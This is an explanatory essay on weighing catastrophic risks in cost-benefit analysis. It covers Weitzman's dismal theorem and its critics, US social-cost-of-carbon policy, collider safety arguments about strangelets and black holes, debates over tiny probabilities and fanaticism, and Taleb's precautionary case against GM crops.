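3. **An unknown spread.** Nobody knows s, so an analyst has to estimate it from n observations. Weitzman gives large values of s an initial weight proportional to s^(−k), a standard choice for someone with little prior knowledge. After the n observations, the probability of a very large s still falls only as a power of s, namely s^(−(n+k)).
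4. **The predictive distribution.** To forecast Y, the analyst averages over all the values that s might have. The average of many normal curves is a Student-t curve, whose lower tail falls as |Y|^(−(n+k)). More data make this tail thinner, but with any finite amount it remains polynomial.
5. **The divergence.** As Y falls, marginal utility rises as e^(η|Y|). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of probability and marginal utility increases without limit, and expected marginal utility is infinite.

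If people could safely send a small unit of consumption to that future, doing so would be worth any sacrifice today. Discounting would not change this, because an infinite value multiplied by a fixed fraction is still infinite. Economists had been arguing mainly about the discount rate since the British government's Stern Review of 2006 used a very low one to support rapid emission cuts. Weitzman thought this argument might matter less than the tail.

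The expected loss is infinite only if every assumption holds. Step 3 would fail if physics or economics set a firm upper limit on s, and step 5 would fail if marginal utility stopped rising once consumption fell to some low level. It also matters that the polynomial tail applies to the logarithm of consumption. With an exponent of 3, losing 99% of consumption is an eighth as likely as losing 90% if the tail applies to the logarithm, but a thousandth as likely if it applies to consumption itself.

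The amount of data matters more than the infinite expected loss suggests. As consumption drops, the product in step 5 first falls, and it rises only once |Y| exceeds roughly (n + k)/η. With η at 2 and n + k at 10, this turning point is at about 0.7% of today's consumption. With n + k at 100, it is at about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's consumption, which is too little for anyone to live on. The theorem is therefore a serious practical warning only when knowledge is scarce. Weitzman thought it was scarce for climate change, because nobody has seen a planet respond to so much greenhouse gas so quickly. He thought it was much less scarce for asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions astronomers know fairly well.

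### A floor under consumption

Weitzman removed the infinity himself by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life. If people value their lives at λ times a year's consumption, the floor, as a fraction of today's consumption, is [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)). With η at 2, a λ of 100, which is roughly the usual value for one person's life, gives a floor of about 1%. Weitzman thought the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, should be much higher. A λ of 1,000 gives a floor of about 0.1%.

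The answer is now finite but depends heavily on λ. Marginal utility at the floor is about 10,000 times today's level if λ is 100 and a million times if λ is 1,000. Weitzman calculated that to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up about 33% of their consumption if λ is 100 and 83% if it is 1,000. No market or survey shows how much humanity would pay to avoid extinction, so a cost-benefit analyst would have to choose a value for λ, and that choice would largely determine the result.

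### An infinite price for the first unit

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that the first unit of protection can have infinite value without people being willing to pay an infinite amount in total. Suppose consumption is 1 today and will be 1 in the future, except for a 1% chance that it will be zero. With η at 2 and no discounting, the first unit saved for the future has infinite expected value, because it might be all that people have. Once they have saved something, the next unit is worth much less. The best amount to save is about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero consumption is one in a million, the best amount is about 0.6%.

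Millner accepts the arithmetic but questions whether it applies to the climate. The arithmetic depends on a store of goods that will certainly survive the catastrophe, whereas cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely without ruling it out. In his extension of the model, the chance of very high temperatures falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The expected gain from cutting emissions is finite only if g is greater than 1 + γ(η − 1), where η is risk aversion. In DICE γ is 2, and the feedback formula implies that g is 2, so η has to be below 1.5. Economists commonly use higher values. If no affordable policy makes the chance of extreme temperatures fall fast enough, total willingness to pay can be infinite too.

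### Does the theorem prove too much?

Nordhaus made the broadest criticism. He noted that the theorem contains no policy, so it cannot by itself show that any particular policy is worth its cost. It also leads to implausible conclusions. A society with Weitzman's utility function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰, or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

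Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail makes expected losses infinite only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very strong. In his version, the fat tail applies to consumption. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its earlier level shrinks as c^k, expected marginal utility is infinite only when risk aversion, η, is at least k. He estimated k from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, most of them caused by war or turmoil in commodity prices. For all declines of more than about 15%, k was about 4.2, and he concluded that an infinite result would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

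Nordhaus's data are less reassuring about the worst cases. For declines of more than 70%, he estimated k at only 2.4, close to the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman used. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and Liberia's collapse strongly influenced it. National collapses are also an uncertain guide to a global one, because the countries in the sample could still trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world.

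Nordhaus also proposed a physical limit. Ice cores covering 400,000 years suggested to him that climate sensitivity could not be above about 12°C, and a firm limit of this kind rules out infinite losses in his model. Millner adds that the atmosphere takes much longer to reach its final temperature when sensitivity is high, so warming by any given date may be limited. Neither argument limits how much damage that warming could do. If consumption would fall to zero at a temperature the world could reach, the expected loss is again infinite, whatever the shape of the tail beyond that temperature.

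### When a thin tail justifies more action

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck blamed the utility function. Marginal utility should become very large as people approach starvation, he argued, but not infinite. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he therefore stopped marginal utility from rising once warming passed a chosen temperature. He compared two distributions of warming that both give about a 10% chance of 4.5°C or more, and assumed that warming of T reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of what it would otherwise be. With η at 2, his formulas give the following expected marginal utilities, compared with 1 if there were no warming.

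| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 14% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99°C | 1% | 13.0 | 62.6 |

With a cap at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on emission cuts than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to temperatures between about 2°C and 4.5°C, which account for much of the harm under the cap. Pindyck concluded that analysts should consider the whole distribution and the damage at each temperature, not only whether the tail is fat. He still favoured acting quickly if there is a significant chance of warming above 10°C and such warming would be catastrophic, even if the expected loss is finite.

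The last row uses Weitzman's floor of 1% of consumption. Pindyck's simple damage formula reaches that floor only at an absurdly high temperature, but the comparison shows that his argument and Weitzman's are compatible. Any cap makes the result finite, but raising the cap from 15°C to 99°C more than triples the result under a fat tail and barely changes it under a thin one.

In his survey, Millner finds the objection to the utility function the most convincing. He proposes a smooth alternative in which risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does. This removes the mathematical difficulty, but someone must still decide how bad the end of civilisation would be, by choosing a parameter that sets how bad zero consumption is. Raising that parameter from 0.001 to 1 reduces the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, though the result is fairly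 stable above 1.

Asking people about their own preferences might not settle that. Millner shows that even if every person places a finite limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, adding up their preferences can produce a social loss with no limit, because a few extremely cautious people dominate the total. The usual models also describe consumption falling to zero without anyone dying. A real catastrophe on that scale would change the population's size, and economists and philosophers disagree on how to value that change.

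### What Weitzman kept

In his 2011 reply, Weitzman said that he cared more about the basic ideas than the mathematics. He accepted that fat-tailed temperatures alone are not enough for his argument, because a mild damage function makes the losses from even extreme warming look negligible. He objected that the possibility of catastrophe hardly changed the results of standard models. The gradual policies based on those models let greenhouse gases approach 700 parts per million. At that level, his fat-tailed curve gives a 3.2% chance of at least 10°C of warming, compared with 0.1% for a thin-tailed curve.

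In a later paper, *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) retreated further from the infinity, calling it "an absurd result" because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide. He now presented the theorem as a cautionary tale.

That paper contains a much simpler model, with an expected outcome and a catastrophe of probability p. If consumption is 1 in the expected outcome and C in the catastrophe, the social cost of carbon is proportional to (1 − p) + pC^(1 − η). With p at 1% and η at 2, a catastrophe that leaves people a tenth of their consumption raises the social cost of carbon by only 9%. One that leaves them a hundredth roughly doubles it, and one that leaves them a thousandth makes it eleven times as high. The social cost of carbon is finite in all three cases, but an analyst who cannot determine how severe the catastrophe would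 be still cannot estimate it reliably.

Later calculations support this more modest claim. *High Impact, Low Probability* (Dietz 2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a full climate-economy model and found that the results depended strongly on the tail, although the discount rate could still matter. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. Quiggin adds that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are equally unlikely in any one year. Nordhaus came fairly close to this position in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), which concluded that tail events need careful analysis and that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

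### Several catastrophes at once

Climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and money spent on avoiding one cannot be spent on avoiding another. Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes and supposed that people would give up 10% of national income to avoid any one of them if it were the only one. At that rate, avoiding all twelve would take 120% of national income.

Ian Martin and Pindyck turned this into a formal rule in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). For each catastrophe, let w be the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert it if they considered it alone, and let τ be the share that averting it would cost. The benefit is B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and the cost is K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1. Society should avert the set of catastrophes that maximizes the ratio of (1 + the sum of the B terms) to the product of the (1 + K) terms. Because the benefits add while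 the costs multiply, each extra project needs a larger benefit to justify it.

Their numerical illustration uses rough guesses for seven catastrophes. With η at 2, it gives these results.

| Catastrophe | Willingness to pay, considered alone | Cost of averting it | In the best set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 2% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 3% | Yes |
| Floods | 6.1% | 2% | Yes |
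| Storms | 5.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Climate change | 4.8% | 4% | No |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 3% | Yes |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1% | No |

Each of the seven projects passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society should carry out only five. Once it has paid for those five, adding the climate change project would raise the fraction's numerator by 3.5% and its denominator by 4.2%.

The guesses are too rough to show that climate policy is a poor investment. Raising η from 2 to 4 brings climate change into the best set, because its rare but severe losses then count for much more. But the illustration does show a flaw in judging net benefits separately, even when each calculation includes its tail risk correctly. It also weighs against using the dismal theorem to give a single danger unlimited priority, since the same reasoning could apply to several dangers at once.

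### Circular A-4 and the social cost of carbon

American agencies have had little official help with these problems. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, told them to assume in general that society is neutral towards risk. An agency following that advice treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. The circular required a formal analysis of probabilities for rules with effects above $1 billion a year, but it provided no special method for catastrophes. It also advised agencies to consider waiting for better information, especially before large or irreversible investments, and to weigh the benefit of waiting against the harm that delay would do to the public.

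The 2023 version gave agencies more freedom to account for people's aversion to risk. It also replaced the discount rates of 3% and 7% with a rate of 2%, which could fall further for the distant future. At 2%, a loss a century away counts more than two and a half times as much as it does at 3%. These changes lapsed when the 2003 version came back into force in February 2025.

In 2021 the Biden administration set an interim social cost of carbon of $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide, an average over many model runs at a 3% discount rate. To represent worse-than-expected damage, officials also published a figure of $152, which only 5% of the runs exceeded. In December 2023 the EPA raised its central estimate to $190, using newer damage studies and a 2% discount rate. Its method gave more weight to damage in futures where people are poorer, as Weitzman's reasoning suggests it should. The agency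 acknowledged that the estimate still left out many kinds of harm. The estimate also still depended heavily on the discount rate. It was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

On 20 January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the earlier estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the social cost of carbon. In May 2025 the White House's budget office instructed agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. It claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion and assigned no money value to the extra warming. When total costs and benefits are compared, omitting that value has the same effect as setting the social cost of carbon at zero, a figure that neither Nordhaus's model nor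 Weitzman's supports.

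## Particle colliders: very small probabilities of total loss

Physicists debating the risk from particle colliders dealt with much smaller probabilities than economists debating climate change. Most of the physicists' estimates were below one in a million, but the possible loss was the whole planet. A collider accelerates atomic nuclei or smaller particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together, so physicists can study matter as it was just after the Big Bang. The main benefit is knowledge, which has no market price.

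### The scare at Brookhaven

In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together that Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to switch on. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts what followed. A reader asked whether the collider was certain not to make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the idea was incredible. He mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter, but called a disaster implausible. In July *The Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

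In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three mechanisms. The first was a black hole that would swallow the matter around it. They dismissed this because gravity in the collisions would be at least 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force.

The second was a change in empty space itself. Physicists think the vacuum might not be in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough disturbance could tip it into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ that RHIC would produce in ten years.

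The physicists paid most attention to strangelets, which would contain a third, heavier kind of quark in addition to the two kinds in protons and neutrons. A strangelet would be dangerous only if a collision could make one, it lasted for at least a short time, it had a negative charge, and strange matter was stable in large amounts. It would then attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and convert them into more strange matter until the Earth was a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible way for RHIC to make such an object.

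They also pointed to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to block cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies similar to those of older accelerators, without destroying it. This argument has a gap, because when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris flies on at great speed, and a strangelet would probably break up in the lunar rock. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive.

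### How exploding stars give a limit of one in 50 million

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) closed this gap in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Let p be the probability that one collision between heavy nuclei makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

1. Over 10 billion years, such collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space.
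2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
3. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars. Spread over 10 billion years, it would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year, each in an explosion like a supernova.
4. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p must be below 0.0025, and p must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

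RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. Multiplying this by the limit on the risk per collision gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or one in 50 million over ten years. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the true risk were at the limit, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The limit also depends on assumptions about strangelets. For example, strangelets that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second might last long enough to do harm at RHIC but not long enough to travel through space to a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined such loopholes but noted that they did not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

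### What one in 50 million means for 6 billion people

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked the more basic question of how small such a risk has to be. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk at the limit of one in 50 million amounted to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. A risk at that limit is even worse than 120 certain deaths if people dislike a large disaster more than the same number of separate deaths.

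Kent also made a crude estimate of the number of future lives. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives a hundred years, and the Earth has a billion years left, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. The table applies both figures to the limits the two groups derived for ten years of operation.

| Limit | Chance of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths now | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
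| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | 2 million |
| Dar and colleagues | 1 in 50 million | 120 | 2 billion |
| Jaffe and colleagues, middle case | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | 200 billion |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | 1 trillion |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, nuclei collide at about thirty times the energy. Natural collisions at that energy are much rarer, so the same method gives a limit about 50,000 times weaker, or roughly one in 10,000 a year. The limit is weaker because there was less evidence from natural collisions to rule out strangelets, not because anyone had found a new reason to think them more likely.

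Kent criticized physicists for treating the limits as reassuring in themselves. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the review's four physicists withdrew such remarks and said they would not judge what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not ask the government to reapprove the experiments based on the revised case.

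There was no agreed standard for how small the risk had to be. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying all life had exceeded three in a million. With the population of 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent compared colliders with British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled up to everyone on Earth, this gives an acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, two million times stricter than the bound derived from exploding stars.

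### Posner's calculation

Richard Posner's estimate that RHIC had a net benefit of minus $100 million comes from his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, sets out the inputs:

- Posner assumed that the research was worth $250 million a year for ten years. After subtracting the collider's cost of $1.7 billion, this left a gain of about $400 million.
- He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubling them to allow for future lives and pricing each at $50,000.
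- He put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million a year. That is an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years at a 3% discount rate.

Posner chose the probability as a compromise between the two groups' upper limits, so he was treating a limit as an estimate. He also valued each life at $50,000 instead of his usual few million dollars, arguing that people care much less about risks below one in a million.

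The result is sensitive to both inputs. With a value of life fifty times higher, the expected loss is about $25 billion and the collider fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. With the limit from exploding stars, which is fifty times lower than Posner's probability, the expected loss is only about $10 million and the collider passes. The two changes together cancel out, leaving the net benefit at minus $100 million. Even with no risk, the collider would fail if its research were worth slightly less than $200 million a year, and Posner suspected the true figure was close to zero.

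Parson thought the exercise useful because it makes people ask what a collider is for and who should control the risk. He doubted that such flexible numbers could settle the matter, and expected the decision to depend on whether people put prudence or the pursuit of knowledge first.

### The Large Hadron Collider and stable black holes

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. By the time CERN, the European physics laboratory, was ready to start the LHC in 2008, public concern had shifted to black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to create black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this process.

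Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, first compared the machine with nature. Cosmic rays at least as energetic as LHC collisions have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. But a black hole from a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one from the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The review therefore relied on further arguments:

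1. If colliding particles can form a black hole, basic quantum physics says that it can decay back into the same particles, even without Hawking radiation.
2. If black holes were somehow stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and billions of them would have built up inside it without visible effect.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and astronomers can see very old ones.

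Ellis and colleagues also thought strangelets were less likely at the LHC than at RHIC. Measurements at RHIC fitted a simple model in which particles come out of an extremely hot furnace. Ellis and colleagues compared finding a strangelet among those particles to finding an ice cube in a furnace, and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

The review gave no probability of catastrophe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the review's co-authors, Michelangelo Mangano, said at a conference that the probability was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that such a small number means little when the reasoning behind it has a far greater chance of being wrong.

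### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The possible flaw adds about one in a million to the probability of disaster, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's estimate. A more precise calculation within the report would hardly change this. If the report had estimated 10%, the same chance of error would barely matter.

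Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. One statistical study cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the best-known ones. The argument from exploding stars has about thirty steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

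Errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Atmospheric models similarly failed to predict the ozone hole because they left out important chemical reactions.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if one of those collisions had destroyed the planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using when the Earth formed, and still put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year.

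That outcome suggests that the hardest part of the formula to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Most flawed arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway, so this probability should be roughly what a well-informed person would have believed without the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows the figure for colliders. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, a number chosen for illustration, the figure would have to be below 0.15% even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They consider it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a further argument. Many physicists would reply that the theoretical case against stable, neutral black holes is such an argument.

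The best way to guard against a flawed safety argument is to have several arguments that do not share the same weak points. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If the chance of disaster when they all fail is one in a thousand, the added risk is one in a trillion, compared with one in a million for a single argument. The LHC's safety case works partly in this way, since the evidence from white dwarfs is needed only if the theory of black-hole decay is wrong.

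But the arguments must be independent. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a single mistaken idea undermines all three arguments, adding a fourth that relies on the same idea does not reduce that chance. Kent noted that the evidence from the Moon and stars still depends on theory, so an error in the theory could weaken both.

Physicists and their critics also disagreed about who should look for such errors. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous experiments. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed a "red team" that would try to prove an experiment dangerous while a "blue team" assessed it neutrally. Kapusta replied that physicists already enjoy attacking each other's work, but he thought it reasonable for outsiders to want two opposing sides. A red team would have cost little compared with the expected loss it might have prevented. On Posner's figures,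 delaying RHIC by six months would have cost at most $125 million in research, and would have removed an expected loss of $500 million if a study in that time was sure to reveal any real danger.

### Tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes

If a chance of one in 50 million matters, so might a chance of one in 10³⁰, provided that the stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. A rule is "fanatical" if it lets tiny chances of vast outcomes outweigh any certain, ordinary benefit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about the risks of advanced AI, considers the objection that its own principle would then forbid almost anything. It replies that the objection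 hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Colliders are a much better test of the objection because the probabilities claimed for them are tiny.

Ord and colleagues considered someone who refuses to drop a pencil in case it destroys the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reasoning relies on nobody being able to describe how either choice would cause a disaster, so it does not work for strangelets, which someone can describe and which only switching on the collider could produce.

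Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. Suppose you have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. A devil offers you a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them your ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and you will almost certainly die at once. You can accept every swap, refuse one and give up a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements must make things better overall.

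**Bounded utility** limits how good or bad an outcome can be, much as Weitzman's floor on consumption limited climate losses. Suppose the badness of n billion deaths is n/(n + 10), which never exceeds 1. Destroying the Earth and 10¹⁷ future lives then has a badness of almost exactly 1. A one-in-50-million chance of this is as bad as about 200 certain deaths, compared with 2 billion if there were no limit. Counting future lives therefore no longer makes the expected loss enormous, and the result is close to Kent's figure of 120.

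The same formula has a drawback near its limit. It ranks a 99% chance of ten trillion deaths as better than a certain one trillion, because both are already close to the worst possible score. It also gives a new disaster about 10,000 times less weight if a trillion people have already died in other disasters. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), objects that on views like this, a choice made today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He concludes that fanaticism may be the lesser evil. Jeffrey Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principles behind such arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, though weaker versions of them support it. He finds all the consistent positions very strange.

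**Ignoring very small probabilities** is simpler. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men did not worry about it. By that rule, every limit in the table above would count as zero, including the one that allows 60,000 expected deaths. Even with a lower threshold, small risks can add up. If people ignore everything below one in a million, a thousand projects each with a one-in-two-million risk of extinction will all go ahead, with a combined risk of about one in 2,000.

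Posner's lower value of life was a milder version of this remedy, and it led to the odd result that he priced the death of a quarter of humanity at five times the death of everyone. Parson reports that Posner's figure was $600 trillion for an asteroid strike that killed everyone and $3,000 trillion for a more likely strike that killed 1.5 billion people.

**Risk-weighted expected utility**, which Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), changes how much weight probabilities receive. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

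REU = u₁ + r(P(u₂ or better)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃ or better)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it describes a cautious person who gives a 50% chance of an improvement only a quarter of the improvement's full value. The more r reduces the weight of improvements, the closer the rule comes to judging a choice only by its worst outcome.

With r(p) = p², Buchak's rule gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge gain a weight of only one in 10¹⁸, so the mugger has to promise a billion times more, though a big enough promise still succeeds. The rule gives a small chance of disaster about twice the weight it has in an ordinary expected-value calculation, which turns Kent's 120 expected deaths into 240. On its own, the rule therefore does not prevent fanaticism about catastrophes.

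The rule can also lead someone to refuse free information, which undermines the case for studying a danger before acting. Richard Pettigrew raised a more troubling possibility in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024). The worst outcome may be a long future full of misery rather than extinction, so a sufficiently cautious version of the rule could rank an early end to humanity above its survival.

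## Genetically modified crops: the precautionary principle and the risk of ruin

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually so that the plant makes its own insecticide or survives a weedkiller. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and four colleagues made the best-known argument against them in 2014. They argued that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong with GM crops and that the harm could spread around the world, so governments should limit the crops severely, however large the benefits. Unlike the physicists who studied whether a collider might destroy the Earth, they did not describe how the catastrophe would happen or put a limit on its probability.

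### What farmers gained

American farmers began growing GM crops on a large scale in 1996. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, combined the results of 147 studies. The table shows the average difference from non-GM crops.

| | Insect-resistant crops | Herbicide-tolerant crops | All GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +25% | +9% | +22% |
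| Quantity of pesticide | −42% | +2% | −37% |
| Farmers' profit | +69% | +64% | +68% |

Comparisons like these can exaggerate the benefit, because better farmers often buy new seed first. Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial in Bangladesh by randomly choosing which villages received insect-resistant aubergines. The GM aubergines yielded about 51% more than ordinary ones.

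American figures are less impressive. The US National Academies' 2016 report *Genetically Engineered Crops* found no sign in national statistics that GM seed had made maize, cotton or soybean yields grow faster. Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that GM crops had cut American insecticide use by 56 million kilograms since 1996 but raised herbicide use by 239 million, largely because weeds had evolved resistance to the main weedkiller. Weight is a crude measure of harm, though, because some pesticides are far more toxic per kilogram than others.

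Graham Brookes, a consultant whose work the seed company Bayer has helped fund, estimated that genetically modified crops raised farm income worldwide by a total of $261 billion between 1996 and 2020. Even if the true figure is much lower, a net-benefit argument based on measured effects probably favours the crops, but Taleb's objection is about a harm that nobody has measured.

### Why Taleb and colleagues reject the sum

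In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb and his colleagues accept cost-benefit analysis for most decisions. They sort risks by how far the harm can spread and whether its distribution has thin or fat tails.

| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread through the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
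| Fat tail | Safe with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

Nassim Taleb and his coauthors expect thin tails where mishaps are independent, because many small losses then average out. They expect fat tails where the parts of a system depend on each other and one failure sets off more, as when banks failed in 2008. If such a chain of failures can reach the whole planet, it can cause ruin. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. No finite benefit can outweigh a chance of infinite harm, however small that chance is.

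They put GM crops in the last cell of the table for several reasons:

1. Pollen and seed carry the altered genes out of the field. Once these genes have spread into wild plants, nobody can take them back.
2. Farmers grow the same crops over enormous areas. In 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans were GM, and maize is an ingredient of many processed foods, so a harm to health could reach nearly everyone.
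3. Evolution and traditional breeding try out changes slowly and locally, and harmful ones tend to die out before they spread. Genetic engineers skip this test.
4. No trial can reproduce all the conditions that a crop will meet in the real world.

Taleb and colleagues treat nuclear power more leniently. A reactor accident can be terrible, but they think its effects are local and well studied, so cost-benefit analysis is adequate for a small number of reactors. (Taleb disclosed a fee for lecturing to an association of American nuclear operators in 2011.) They exempt vaccines for the same reason. They also argue that doubts about the science should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely.

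### Ruin under repeated exposure

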